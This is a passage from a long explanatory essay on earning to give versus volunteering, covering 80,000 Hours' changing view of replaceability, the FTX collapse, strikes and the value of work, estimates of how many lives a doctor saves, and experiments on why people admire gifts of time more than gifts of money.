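The third row is the natural one to use if half of Sophie's work would happen anyway because her replacement is half as good, since the people her money hires will probably come from the same pool. The last row is extreme, because she could donate to a different charity, but it shows that a charity that would struggle to replace her would also struggle to find people to hire with her donation. If the charity has many good applicants, her own application adds little and her money adds a lot.

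Many people can cook or serve at a soup kitchen after a short introduction, so workers there are much easier to replace than people in the careers MacAskill discusses. This makes the case for donating instead stronger.

### The retreat on replaceability

In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of replaceability, in which a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero because somebody else would otherwise take it. It feared that this had discouraged people from joining good organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

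The main correction was that replaceability shows that you do less good in a job than you appear to, but not how much less. The employer may not find anyone else at that salary. If you get the offer, you are probably the best candidate, and you may be much better than the next one. Whoever would have taken your job is also free to do something else.

*Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd 2012), a thesis, had examined that last effect, the chain of replacements that follows when one person takes a job. Suppose Sophie would do 10 units of good running a kitchen and Ben would do 9. If she declines, Ben leaves a homeless shelter to run the kitchen, and the shelter replaces him with Cara, who does 6 units of good there instead of his 9. If Cara would otherwise have done nothing for charity, Sophie's acceptance adds one unit at the kitchen and three at the shelter, four times the gain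 found by comparing only Sophie and Ben at the kitchen.

80,000 Hours still thought replaceability gave some support to earning to give, but called it a relatively weak argument. It put more weight on comparative advantage, the good evidence about where donations help most, and the freedom to switch donations as needs change. This made the case roughly the same as Yudkowsky's again.

### When the well-paid job does harm

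MacAskill's most controversial claim is that it is often better to donate from a morally controversial job than from a harmless one that pays less. If an engineer turns down a post at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and probably care less about carbon emissions. On his view, then, an engineer who accepts the job causes harm only if she does more damage than her replacement would. He mentions Friedrich Engels, who worked in a business he hated to support Karl Marx. MacAskill excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as drug dealing and child trafficking.

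80,000 Hours withdrew much of its support for this reasoning in 2015. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large, and the true share is seldom clear. The charity also pointed out that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would have shot him a moment later. A utilitarian may struggle to explain why, if the man loses only a second of life. But utilitarians have other reasons to avoid harmful jobs, which can damage your character or encourage others to take them.

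For the lawyer, H depends on what she does in her extra hour. If she drafts an ordinary lease, H is probably close to zero. If she helps a restaurant chain avoid paying its cooks for overtime, she may cost the cooks far more than $100, and "another lawyer would have done it" would be a poor defence.

### Hours that nobody will buy

Kling's readers had already objected that many jobs offer no extra paid hours, and even people who can find some may earn less for them. *The Impact you can (and can’t) Make in an Hour* gives the example of a teacher who earns $40,000 for forty weeks, or $1,000 a week. In the summer he can perhaps get a job at $10 an hour, or $400 a week, so giving up an hour then costs him less than half of what his salary suggests. The essay's guess is that for people in the technology industry, whose reward for long hours is mostly a better chance of promotion, an extra hour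 is worth between a quarter and a half of an average one.

The essay then calculates how much volunteering reduces the donations of somebody who earns $100 an hour on average. An extra hour of work earns her only half that, she donates half of what she earns from it, and half of her volunteering replaces leisure rather than work. Each hour of volunteering therefore reduces her donations by $12.50. That would pay for about 19 meals at the soup kitchen, fewer than the 40 she can cook in an hour, so it seems she should volunteer.

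But this is a forecast of her behavior, and she also needs to know her options. If she can spend a free hour either on overtime or in the kitchen, she gives up the same leisure either way, so the last halving doesn't apply. The middle one doesn't apply either if she chooses to donate all her overtime pay. She can then give $50, which provides 75 meals. She should still donate, though this is now less than twice the 40 meals she could provide by serving. If nobody will pay her for the hour, she earns nothing to donate, so she can provide meals only by serving.

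One reader replied that extra hours can also be worth more than average ones. He wrote that junior doctors earned $25 an hour during the week, one and a half times that for overtime and about three times that for covering shifts. The essayist answered that someone who works 80 hours a week instead of 40 seldom doubles her lifetime earnings. Both may be right, because hospitals pay by the shift and software firms do not. Whether the argument applies to someone depends on how much they would earn from an extra hour of work.

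### Budgets instead of single hours

The essay's other objection is that people do not plan their lives one hour at a time. It proposes a weekly time budget, with perhaps 50 hours for work, 10 for other projects that do good, and the rest for whatever you like. You can then volunteer in your free time without asking each time whether you should be working instead. The essay also says that serving soup does too little good to belong in the altruistic part of the budget, so it would count as recreation.

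This is sensible advice for anyone who would otherwise feel guilty about every film she watches. She still has to compare serving with earning when she decides how large each part of the budget should be. If she plans to give 100 hours a year to the kitchen, she can compare that with 100 hours of paid consulting. A yearly comparison is also more realistic, since few clients will buy a single hour but some will buy a project.

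### Could hired staff drive volunteers away?

The lawyer's $100 pays a cook for five hours. If volunteers who learn about the paid cook withdraw more than five hours of equally good work, perhaps because they feel that cooking is now just somebody's job, the kitchen has less labour than it did before her donation. Other kitchens that cannot afford staff may also resent this one and stop lending it equipment or people.

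Some groups also need people to turn up in person. Conservationists in Ukraine used to confiscate endangered snowdrops from traders at railway stations, with the police and reporters present. They were always short of people who would persist after a setback, and they thought they would lose too much if the public saw them as a business. In a comment on *Money*, a volunteer for the foundation behind Wikipedia wrote that rich people's money was welcome but their knowledge was "even nicer". The foundation looked for many small donors, partly to protect its editorial independence and partly because donors feel a bond with the project.

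These are good reasons to be careful about how a charity spends money, but weaker reasons for the lawyer not to donate, because the kitchen does not have to pay for work that volunteers enjoy. It can spend the $100 on food or hire someone to scrub the pots, which few people volunteer to do. It might also hire a coordinator to recruit more volunteers. If it has more money than it can use, she can ask what else it needs.

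### Charities that need people more than money

80,000 Hours recommends that someone who could donate, say, $30,000 a year ask a charity whether it would rather have the money or have her on staff and get no donation. The answers will vary because some organisations have plenty of good applicants but cannot afford to hire them, while others have had a post open for months.

Kaufman first earned money to donate and later took a job meant to do good directly. In 2012 a software engineer at Google could earn $250,000, donate half of it, and pay for nearly two charity directors at $65,000 each. Kaufman told a radio station in 2022 that he and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over thirteen years, half of it to charities recommended by GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do. He estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives. That year he left Google to work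 on detecting new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their work.

His new job used his technical skills, and few people could do it, unlike serving soup. The move was arguably consistent with his advice to donate money, not time, because his 2011 exception for skilled work the charity would otherwise have to buy covers something quite similar.

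### People who cannot earn to give

The case for donating fails for people who earn little more than the cook, but it still applies to some manual workers. 80,000 Hours notes that a tenth of American plumbers earned more than $99,000 a year in 2021, and gives the example of a teacher who tutors privately and donates the extra income.

MacAskill also discusses the risks that people who plan to earn and donate will never get a high-paying job, will burn out in one they dislike, or will adopt the habits of richer colleagues and stop donating. He suggests that they visit the projects they fund, announce their plans so publicly that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed. These measures might help with the last risk in particular. They will do little for someone who dreads going to work, and 80,000 Hours tells such people to do something else.

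### What if everyone donated?

The lawyer is deciding what to do with her own next hour, given what other people are already doing. Donating can be the right choice for her even though no one would be left to cook if every volunteer went to the office and sent a cheque instead. Similarly, a careers adviser can tell one student to become a dentist without wanting every student to become one.

The advice also stops applying if enough people follow it. As more people donate and fewer cook, kitchens have to pay more to attract cooks. Once cooks cost more than $75 an hour, the lawyer's $100 buys fewer meals than she could cook herself, so she should cook instead. She also has no reason to think less of the cooks, since her donation would be useless without them.

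Published advice reaches many people at once. If 80,000 Hours persuades a thousand graduates to donate, it cannot judge the effect as if it had persuaded only one. It has to estimate how many donors the charities it cares about can use, and how many of those graduates would do more good working for those charities.

### The change in career advice after 2015

80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years. Since about 2015 it has emphasised it less, favouring research, advocacy and policy, according to *80,000 Hours*, an entry in an effective altruist forum's reference pages. By the end of 2020 the movement had admitted, in published replies to its critics, that it had made a mistake in becoming too closely associated with earning to give.

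The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known person earning to give and had intended to donate tens of billions of dollars. FTX had taken billions from its customers' deposits to rescue an affiliated hedge fund. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its website and later wrote that it felt ashamed of having promoted him.

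The British writer Kenan Malik argued in 2023 that MacAskill's reasoning about harmful jobs could be used to excuse even Bankman-Fried, who might say that another swindler would have given less to charity. This seems unfair to MacAskill, who had excluded clearly criminal careers, and there is no reason to think that somebody else was waiting to take the same deposits. But Malik is right that "someone else would have done it" is a dangerously convenient thought for someone who stands to make a fortune. *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of the current career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, advises readers to refuse a job that seems morally wrong even if its benefits appear to outweigh its harms.

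This has little bearing on a lawyer who works an extra hour for an ordinary client. FTX is evidence about the temptations of great wealth, which 80,000 Hours says are not a big concern for people in regular jobs such as accounting or medicine.

The charity published a rewritten edition of its career book on 26 May 2026, according to *Your Biggest Lever*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Todd. The 80,000 Hours chapter describes earning to give as a baseline. Many people could do it and save perhaps 100 lives or more, but the charity thinks most of its readers can do better through research, government, communicating ideas or building organisations. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who suit a well-paid career and don't suit the other paths, or who want to support a cause that is short of funds. It also says that persuading two other people to earn to give does about twice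 as much good as doing it yourself.

So the charity now prefers direct work to donating for many of its readers, but it means work that is skilled and usually scarce. Its view of volunteering at a soup kitchen has hardly changed. 80,000 Hours calls it odd for a corporate lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour to volunteer for minimum-wage labour, when her pay for that hour could fund a hundred people to do it.

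Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, whatever their job. In *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), it says it has reached 10,000 pledges and eventually wants a million pledgers. It targets people who can afford to give and does not plan to organise groups for those earning to give, who are a small part of its membership. Of about 2,400 pledgers who reported their income in one recent year, 243 gave more than 20% of it and 121 gave more than half, according to *Thoughts on earning to give (MCF 2024 memo)*.

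The strategy also says that Giving What We Can sees the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers. It has weak evidence that many of the rest are not keeping their pledge, and weaker evidence that many others give without reporting it. This is awkward for anyone who recommends donating instead of serving, since a kitchen manager can see whether a volunteer has turned up. If the lawyer gives up her shift to donate, she would be wise to set up the payment first.

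## Attempts to measure what low-paid work is worth

A soup kitchen can hire a cook for $20 an hour, but an hour of cooking may be worth far more than $20 to the people who eat the meals. If so, people who tell the lawyer to donate instead may have undervalued the work. Martin Luther King famously made a similar claim about refuse collectors in *All Labor Has Dignity*.

### King in Memphis

On 1 February 1968, a faulty truck in Memphis crushed two refuse collectors, Echol Cole and Robert Walker, who were sheltering in the back from the rain. The historian Michael Honey writes in *Introductory Essay* that the city had kept outdated trucks running to save money and paid most of its 1,300 sanitation workers the minimum wage of $1.60 an hour. Eleven days after the deaths, 1,300 Black men went on strike, according to the King Institute's *Memphis Sanitation Workers' Strike*.

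King spoke to the strikers and their supporters in a crowded church on 18 March. He told them that the person who picks up the rubbish is in the end "as significant as the physician", because diseases spread if he doesn't do his job. He also called it a crime for people in a rich country to receive starvation wages.

The complaint about wages does not depend on the comparison with doctors, because someone who works full time in a rich country should not go hungry even if his job is fairly unimportant. A refuse collector's dignity does not depend on the comparison either, if dignity means the equal standing owed to everyone, though King tied the dignity of labour to work that "serves humanity". The comparison does give people a reason to hold refuse collectors in higher esteem. But it concerns the total value of their work, since diseases spread when nobody collects the rubbish, not when one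 collector stays at home.

### Refuse collectors and bank clerks on strike

New York's sanitation workers had gone on strike a few weeks earlier. Memphis Public Library's *New York Sanitationmen Strike!* describes how 7,000 men gathered near City Hall early on 2 February. Their union had 10,000 members and wanted a rise of $600 a year, among other things. Within nine days, nearly 100,000 tons of rubbish lay in the streets. Time's *New York* reports that rats ran through the piles, fires broke out all over town, and officials declared the city's first general health emergency since a polio epidemic in 1931. Untapped Cities' *Today in NYC History* (2015) recounts that the mayor refused to give in to what he called blackmail, but the state governor offered $425 and arbitration, and the men accepted.

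Ireland's bank staff stayed on strike far longer in 1970, and the country seemed to cope far better. The strike closed the main banks, which held about 60% of deposits, from 1 May until 17 November. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, explains that people wrote cheques that nobody could clear, and shops and pubs accepted them from customers they knew. One publican held cheques for thousands of pounds but was not worried because he dealt only with regulars. British pounds also circulated, and some smaller banks stayed open.

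The Irish bank strikes probably did more economic harm than the popular story suggests, which weakens the case that refuse collectors are worth more than bankers. Bank Underground's *The Cheque Republic* (2016) quotes a builder with ten employees who said he would have been hiring thirty without the strike. Krueger argues that the economy could not have continued this way much longer, because everyone was accumulating uncleared cheques and would eventually have stopped accepting them.

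Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, studied an earlier strike, in 1966, which closed 829 of Ireland's 836 commercial bank branches for three months. Official and independent forecasters had expected the economy to grow by 3.5% to 3.8% that year, but it grew by 0.8%. Electricity production fell by 8.6% in the first month. One producer of baked beans had five people working full time on getting cheques cashed around the country. There were also a British seamen's strike and other disputes that year, so the bank closures may not account for the whole shortfall. Still, Horgan, Kenny and Lennard make a good case that an economy can survive without banks but lose a good deal.

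The 1966 dispute in Ireland was also mainly about the pay of junior staff, and most of the strikers were not the kind of bankers who annoy the public. If the closures had been harmless, that would have been better evidence about the work of clerks and cashiers than about the work of investment bankers.

Even a perfect comparison of the two strikes would not tell a newcomer which job to take, because a strike stops all the work at once and so can't show what one more worker would add. New York's 100,000 tons in nine days come to about 11,000 tons a day, or slightly over a ton for each union member. If one member had stayed at home on an ordinary day, his colleagues could have collected his ton by working a little later. If the city had hired a 10,001st collector, there would have been no more rubbish to collect, and he would mainly have shortened everyone else's day.

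A strike also exaggerates the value of work whose absence people notice quickly. If every cancer researcher stopped for nine days, hardly any patient would notice that month, though the delay might eventually lead to many deaths.

Strikes are much more informative about workers' bargaining power than about how useful each worker is. A refuse collector who stops work alone can withhold the collection of about a ton a day. Ten thousand who stop together can withhold almost the whole value of refuse collection, so they can raise their pay without becoming any more useful. The Memphis collectors did much the same job as those in New York, and walked out two days after the New York strike ended. They were still on strike when King spoke to them five weeks later, probably more because of who held power in Memphis than because of how useful they were.

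### How many lives does one more doctor save?

King assumed that the physician was significant. Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, tried to work out how significant he himself was. In *How many lives does a doctor save?* (Lewis 2015), part of a series first published in 2012, he estimated that an average doctor in Britain saves about 90 lives in a career, but that becoming a doctor saves only about 20. He later revised both numbers downwards.

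The revised calculation begins with 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, which measures health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. These are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. John Bunker, Howard Frazier and Frederick Mosteller had used trial results for important treatments to estimate that medicine gives the average person about five more years of life and relieves about five years of poor health. Lewis counted each year of relief as a quarter of a healthy year, which makes 6.25 DALYs averted per person. Britain has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so each doctor's share is 6,250 divided by 3, or about 2,100 DALYs. At 30 DALYs per life, that equals 70 lives.

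This is an average, and Lewis wanted to know what one more doctor adds. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*, he plots countries' lost DALYs against their number of doctors and fits a curve:

DALYs lost per 100,000 people = 500,000 / (8.96 + doctors per 100,000) + 25,060

(The published note has 50,000 instead of 500,000, but only 500,000 gives the results in the text.) The curve falls steeply at first and is almost flat at Britain's position. With 300 doctors it gives 26,678 DALYs, and with 301 it gives 26,673. The additional doctor averts about 5 DALYs a year, which over forty years is 200 DALYs, or seven lives.

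Countries with more doctors are also richer, and wealth improves health in many other ways. Lewis ran a regression that controlled for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality. The estimated effect of an extra doctor fell by about half, to 2.5 DALYs a year, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He then suggested dividing this figure by at least two because nurses, laboratory staff and others deserve much of the credit, and by at least two again because another applicant would take your place at medical school.

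| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 90 lives | 70 lives |
| One more doctor | 25 lives | 7 lives |
| After controlling for wealth and other factors | Partly included above | About 3 lives |
| After further corrections, including for replacement | 20 lives | 1 or 2 lives |

Halving 100 DALYs twice leaves 25, which is less than one life, so Lewis's final guess is a little high. It is also very rough, because comparisons between about 200 countries can't cleanly separate the effect of doctors from everything else that differs between them, and DALYs leave out much of the comfort a doctor gives a frightened patient. But the gap between 70 lives and one or two is so large that even considerable errors wouldn't change the main point, which is that one more British doctor adds little even though medicine can be extremely valuable in total.

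If anything, Lewis's account of history supports King. He attributes most of the rise in life expectancy since the nineteenth century to better food, safer jobs, sanitation and knowledge of how diseases spread, and a smaller part to medicine. In Britain, deaths from tuberculosis had fallen by about 80% before doctors had effective drugs for it. King may have overrated the physician's contribution, although refuse collection is only one part of keeping a city clean.

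A worker's marginal value depends more on where they work than on who they are. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* applies the model to Burundi, which has about 10 doctors per 100,000 people, and finds that one more would avert 141 DALYs a year, more than fifty times the British figure for the same training and the same long hours. Lewis warns that poor countries may need community health workers most, but the comparison still shows that a low marginal value reflects little about the worker. Few people will respect their doctor less after reading his calculation, and they have no better reason to look down on a cook whose kitchen already has enough cooks.

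Lewis also compared his work with his donations. In his first year as a doctor he gave about £10,000, half of it to global health charities. That half, about $8,000, would save 1.6 lives at $5,000 a life, while his clinical work saved perhaps a tenth of a life. The argument that a lawyer does more good by donating than by volunteering at a soup kitchen therefore also lowers the estimated value of being a doctor, one of the most admired jobs. Lewis considered choosing a high-paying specialty to donate more, but eventually left clinical practice to work on preventing biological catastrophes.

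### "A Bit Rich"

In *A Bit Rich* (2009), the New Economics Foundation, a British research group, estimated the social value of six jobs. It tried to show that hospital cleaners do more good than their pay suggests, and that some bankers do much less.

| Job | Pay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital cleaner | £6.26 an hour | Over £10 of value for each £1 of pay |
| Childcare worker | £10,000 to £13,000 a year | £7 to £9.50 of value for each £1 of pay |
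| Recycling worker | £6.10 an hour | £12 of value for each £1 of pay |
| City banker | £500,000 to £10 million a year | £7 destroyed for each £1 created |
| Advertising executive | £50,000 to £12 million a year | About £11 destroyed for each £1 created |
| Tax accountant | £75,000 to £200,000 a year | £47 destroyed for each £1 created |

The two halves of the table use different ratios, value divided by pay for the cleaner and harm divided by benefit for the banker, so their figures do not belong on a single scale. The Foundation nevertheless describes the advertising executive as almost the exact reverse of the cleaner. Dividing by pay also means that if the hospital halved the cleaner's wage, she would appear to create over £20 for every £1 instead of £10, although her work would be the same.

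The Foundation counted the infections that hospital cleaners prevent and their contribution to the rest of the hospital's social value. It admits that separating their contribution from everyone else's is almost impossible. A hospital would have to close without cleaners, but also without nurses or electricity. If you credited each of these with everything that would stop without it, you would count the same patients several times.

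The other estimates depend on equally large assumptions. The childcare estimate assumes that the care is good. It starts at £7 for the benefits of letting parents work, and rises to £9.50 when it includes the value of preventing social problems, which good early care might do. The estimate for bankers compares the City of London's usual contribution to the economy with the cost of the crisis, so the result would have been very different in 2006. For tax accountants, the Foundation treated every pound of avoided tax as a pound the government could have spent on something as valuable as universal childcare, although governments do not always spend so well.

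The New Economics Foundation says it deliberately chose jobs that illustrate the problem and did not aim for precision. It is fair to read the report as an argument that pay and social value can diverge. That claim is plausible, but the ratios are too weak to show by how much.

Suppose these estimates were right and held for each additional hour of work. Someone who earned £60 an hour and spent one hour cleaning a hospital would create about £63 of social value. If she spent that hour at her own job and donated the £60, the hospital could hire a cleaner for more than nine hours, which would create about £600. A critic who thinks cleaners are worth ten times their wage has therefore given her a strong reason to pay for more cleaning rather than do it herself.

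The figures for well-paid jobs are less favourable to her. If she is a tax accountant, most of the value she creates, by the Foundation's count, is her own salary, so earning £60 would destroy nearly £3,000 elsewhere. On these figures, she would do much better to do the cleaning herself.

### Spillovers of whole professions

Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, or spillovers. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) used existing estimates of these spillovers to study whether taxes could move talented people into more useful careers. The estimates suggested that high-paying professions tend to harm outsiders and low-paying ones tend to benefit them. In their model, the best policy was therefore to tax additional income for the rich and subsidise it for the middle class.

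This policy produced small gains. Taxes and subsidies aimed at particular professions did far better in the model, presumably because income is a poor guide to usefulness, as when a surgeon and a currency trader earn the same.

This is more careful work than *A Bit Rich*, but it includes little about cleaners or cooks. Lockwood and colleagues give teaching and scientific research as examples of low-paying professions, but these are low-paying only compared with finance and law. They also call the spillovers "poorly measured". 80,000 Hours' *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* warns readers not to take their estimates for the eleven highest-earning professions literally, because economists have published so little on the subject.

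The lawyer should still consider that law compares unfavorably. Donating an hour's pay remains better than cooking unless her legal work does enough harm to cancel out the 110 additional meals, or about $73 worth of the cook's time. She cannot determine this from an average for the whole profession, because the harm depends on what she does in that hour.

### Why caring jobs might pay less

A care pay penalty is how much less carers earn than people with similar education, experience and hours in other work. *A Bit Rich* compares childcare workers with bankers rather than with similar workers, so it does not measure this penalty, but it suggests possible causes.

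Part of the benefit of good childcare goes to people who don't pay for it, such as the child's future employers and neighbours. Parents pay for what their own family gets, and often can't afford even that. Where the government pays instead, wages depend on its budget. The New Economics Foundation reported high vacancy rates in nursing and social work, which would probably push pay up if employers could compete freely for staff.

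Carers may also bargain badly because the people they look after would be the first to suffer in a strike. Many will hesitate to strike for that reason, and employers know this. A strike by refuse collectors, by contrast, leaves rubbish piling up in front of everyone, including local politicians. Mill attributed women's low pay to custom crowding them into a few occupations, which could add to the effect, since women do most care work.

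Smith would have suggested that caring for children may pay poorly because people who enjoy it accept less money. The Foundation objects that unpleasant and dangerous jobs such as fishing and refuse collection don't pay well either. This doesn't refute Smith, because fishermen might earn even less if fishing were safe. One could test Smith's explanation by checking whether people who move into caring jobs take a pay cut and are glad they did.

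These causes call for different remedies. If outsiders get much of the benefit, a subsidy would make sense. If carers can't afford to strike, they may need a union, arbitration or a legal minimum. If they are happy to trade some pay for work they like, there may be nothing to remedy, though employers have a motive to believe this too readily.

### What a low wage means for the lawyer

People who say that a cook is underpaid may mean that an extra hour of his work does more good than his wage reflects. This is very likely true in a soup kitchen, since the people who eat there can't pay. But a meal is worth just as much whether the lawyer cooks it or pays someone else to, so the 150 meals she can pay for are still worth more than the 40 she can cook. If the work does more good than its pay reflects, that is a reason to get more of it done, but it doesn't determine who should do it.

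They may instead mean that the cook is in a weak bargaining position. Suppose his kitchen would pay $28 an hour if it had to, but pays $20 because he has nowhere else to go. The lawyer can treat him more fairly by asking the kitchen to use her donation to pay him $28. Her $100 then buys about three and a half hours of his work and 107 meals, which is 43 fewer than at $20 but still more than twice what she could cook. She may do more for him by supporting a union or a higher minimum wage than by cooking or donating.

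Sometimes the wage is low mainly because many people can do the work, and one more worker adds almost nothing, even to an indispensable kitchen. This is a reason to avoid the crowded job, just as Lewis's figures are a reason for a student to think twice about medicine, but it depends on the kitchen's circumstances. If the cook is ill, no replacement can come and sixty people are waiting outside, the lawyer should do the cooking, because money will not feed them that evening.

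All of these can be true of one job. The Memphis collectors prevented disease and had very little power, and each would have been easy to replace. A sympathetic lawyer could have worked late and given her pay to the strikers' families. Collecting the rubbish herself would have helped the mayor break the strike.

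## Experiments on giving time and giving money

The lawyer's friends will probably admire her more for spending an evening serving soup than for working late and sending a cheque, even if they know the cheque provides almost four times as many meals. She may well prefer serving too. Economists and psychologists have run experiments on both preferences to find out why people favour giving time when money does more good.

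### An experiment with sliders

People might like volunteering because it usually offers company, thanks and a change from the office. Brown and colleagues tested whether people still prefer to volunteer without these benefits, in an experiment with 414 students at Texas A&M University. They circulated the results as a working paper in 2013 and published them in Management Science in 2019. Each student picked one of ten charities and then had 75 minutes for a dull computer task, dragging sliders to set positions. Each finished slider earned 3 or 4 cents.

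Some students could give time, by pressing a button to switch between earning for themselves and earning for the charity. Some could give only money, by donating part of their earnings at the end. Others could do both. The work was identical and the charity received cash in either case, so a gift of time was pay that went straight to the charity. The experimenters put each student's total gift in one envelope, so nobody could look better to them by choosing time.

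| What students could give | Pay per slider for self / for charity | Students | Gave something | Average gift | Share given as time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 3¢ / 3¢ | 81 | 72% | $5.55 | All |
| Money only | 3¢ / none | 48 | 31% | $1.64 | None |
| Either | 3¢ / 3¢ | 43 | 84% | $4.52 | About 75% |
| Either | 4¢ / 3¢ | 45 | 76% | $5.64 | 53% |
| Either | 3¢ / 4¢ | 41 | 80% | $5.78 | 90% |

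Students who could give only time gave more than three times as much as students who could give only money, even though each slider was worth 3 cents to the charity in both cases.

The students in the fourth row earned 4 cents a slider for themselves but only 3 for the charity, so anyone who cared only about the charity's total should have worked for herself and donated the pay. Yet about $2.96 of the average gift of $5.64, slightly over half, came from working for the charity directly. The same work would have brought the charity about $3.95 if the students had earned the money first and then donated it, so their preference for giving time cost the charity about a dollar per student. Pay did influence them, since they gave far more in money when their own work paid better than when the charity's did.

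Brown and colleagues conclude that giving time produces more "warm glow", the economist's term for the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, apart from what it achieves. They also tested other explanations. One was that students gave more time only because the button let them give throughout the session. To test this, they let a further 70 students donate money at any moment. These students gave $2.85 on average, more than the other money group but still about half as much as the time group. The typical student who gave time switched back and forth three times, so students were not just pressing the button and forgetting about it.

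Loss aversion is harder to rule out. People tend to mind losing money they already have more than missing the chance to earn it, and a student who worked for the charity never had the money. In *The Impact of Timing and Type of Donation Decision on Charitable Giving* (2025), Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp let people decide on a donation either before or after working for the money. The timing made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. But they studied only gifts of money, so loss aversion could still make giving time more attractive than giving money.

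The slider experiment is less informative about how people behave outside a laboratory. The students were there for 75 minutes whatever they chose, so giving time reduced their pay but took up no more of their evening. The lawyer would have to travel to the kitchen. The charity's rate of pay also never fell below 75% of the student's own, whereas an hour of the lawyer's cooking provides only about 27% as many meals as an hour of her pay.

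Other researchers disagree about whether people like giving time. Leder, Pastukhov and Schütz report in *Sharing with a stranger* (2020) that people are more generous with time than with money. Reed, Kay and colleagues, in *I Don’t Want the Money, I Just Want Your Time* (2015), assume instead that people are averse to giving time, and argue that a strong sense of oneself as a moral person overcomes the aversion. Both could be right if people like the idea of giving time but dislike losing their free time.

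### What observers admire

Warm glow doesn't explain why people admire volunteers, since the admirer doesn't feel it. Royal Examiner, a local news site, describes a study that asked people about two brothers, Jeff, who gave his time, and Bill, who gave money and saved more lives. 92% thought Jeff led the more admirable life, and 60% thought he had helped more people. So at least 32% admired Jeff more without thinking he had helped more people.

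Yudkin, Prosser and Crockett offer a possible reason in *Actions Speak Louder Than Outcomes in Judgments of Prosocial Behavior* (2018). They distinguish how much a good deed benefits others (its outcome value) from how good it feels to do (its action value). In three experiments, both increased the praise people gave, but action value consistently mattered more. They found no such imbalance for harmful deeds. Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020), in *A Theory of Moral Praise*, similarly argue that the size of an outcome affects blame more than praise.

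People don't give less credit for a deed that is pleasant to do, perhaps because they take the good feeling as a sign that the helper cares. If they also imagine that handing someone a bowl of soup feels better than making a bank transfer, this would explain why they admire the server more than the donor. However, Yudkin and colleagues did not compare giving time with giving money.

Johnson and Park compared giving time with giving money in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time* (2021). Participants read about two donors, Megan and Kate, who each earned about $70,000 a year. Megan spent a week building houses in Nepal, while Kate gave $1,350, about a week's pay, to a charity that hires Nepali carpenters to do the same work. Participants rated whose act was more praiseworthy on a scale from 5 points in favour of one woman to 5 points in favour of the other.

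The table shows how far the average answer favoured the donor of time in three of their studies. The last column gives the effect size d, which is the average divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Choice between | Americans recruited | Lead in praise for time (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in Nepal and a week's pay | 200 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
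| 40 hours and 40 hours' pay, with equal cost and benefit | 301 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| 10 hours and $200 | 200 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 10 hours and "10 hours' worth of her income", $200 | The same 200 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

In the Nepal study, participants thought on average that Kate's money had helped slightly more (d = 0.14), yet they praised Megan more. They also thought Megan cared more about the people she helped and had the better character. Johnson and Park argue that people judge a good deed mostly by what kind of person would do it, and that giving time looks like better evidence of caring.

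The second row comes from a study in which both donors were vets and both gifts saved ten injured animals. Johnson and Park based the amount of money on what each participant would want to be paid for the same hours of work. Participants still thought the gift of time was a much bigger sacrifice (d = 1.27) and had helped the animals more (d = 0.52). At least the second belief was mistaken, because both gifts saved the same number of animals. It made no difference whether the animals were parrots and dolphins or pigeons and rats.

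Giving time also impressed people more than giving money when they were choosing a date or an employee. Johnson and Park wrote 100 profiles using the real giving habits of 100 Americans. A typical difference in hours volunteered changed people's interest in a date by 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.17 for a typical difference in money donated. For job applicants, time mattered about twice as much as money. In another study, 499 people imagined they were considering helping earthquake victims shortly before a date or a business negotiation. Both groups leaned towards giving money, but the date group did so less (d = 0.30). This suggests people have some idea of how giving time will affect others' impressions of them.

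One of Johnson and Park's supplementary studies comes closest to the lawyer's choice. Both donors sometimes worked extra weekend shifts. One worked a shift and donated the pay, and the other volunteered for a shift. Participants still thought better of the volunteer's character, but there was no reliable difference in praise. This is encouraging for the lawyer, because her friends may think less of her donation only because they don't picture the evening she spent in the office. She could tell them she gave the kitchen an hour's pay instead of saying she gave $100. In the table, similar wording reduces time's lead over money by about a third.

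### Results since 2024

Newer experiments also find a preference for giving time. Toure-Tillery and Kassirer (2025), in *Giving Time or Money*, report two main studies with 1,420 people and seven supplementary ones with 3,240. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Their experiments do not repeat the slider task. The economics database IDEAS lists dozens of works that cite Brown and colleagues, but none is identified as a replication in its title.

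Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Giving, People Value Time over Money* (2025) describes the two main studies. In the first, 601 people read about graduate students who were struggling to find volunteers for their research during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of those asked to complete a survey without pay, 60% agreed. Among people paid for the survey, only 33% donated the payment if they had earned it before hearing about the students, compared with 44% if they earned it afterward. Some of the reluctance to give money therefore seems to depend on whether people earned it before or after learning of the need. The lawyer who works an extra hour in order to donate the pay is more like the people who earned it afterward.

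The second study, with 819 people, tested whether donors underestimate what money can do. Some participants read an extra sentence saying that financial gifts to the research fund had been "highly efficient and impactful".

| | Willing to give time | Willing to give money | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| Appeal saying that money was effective | 69% | 63% | 6 points |

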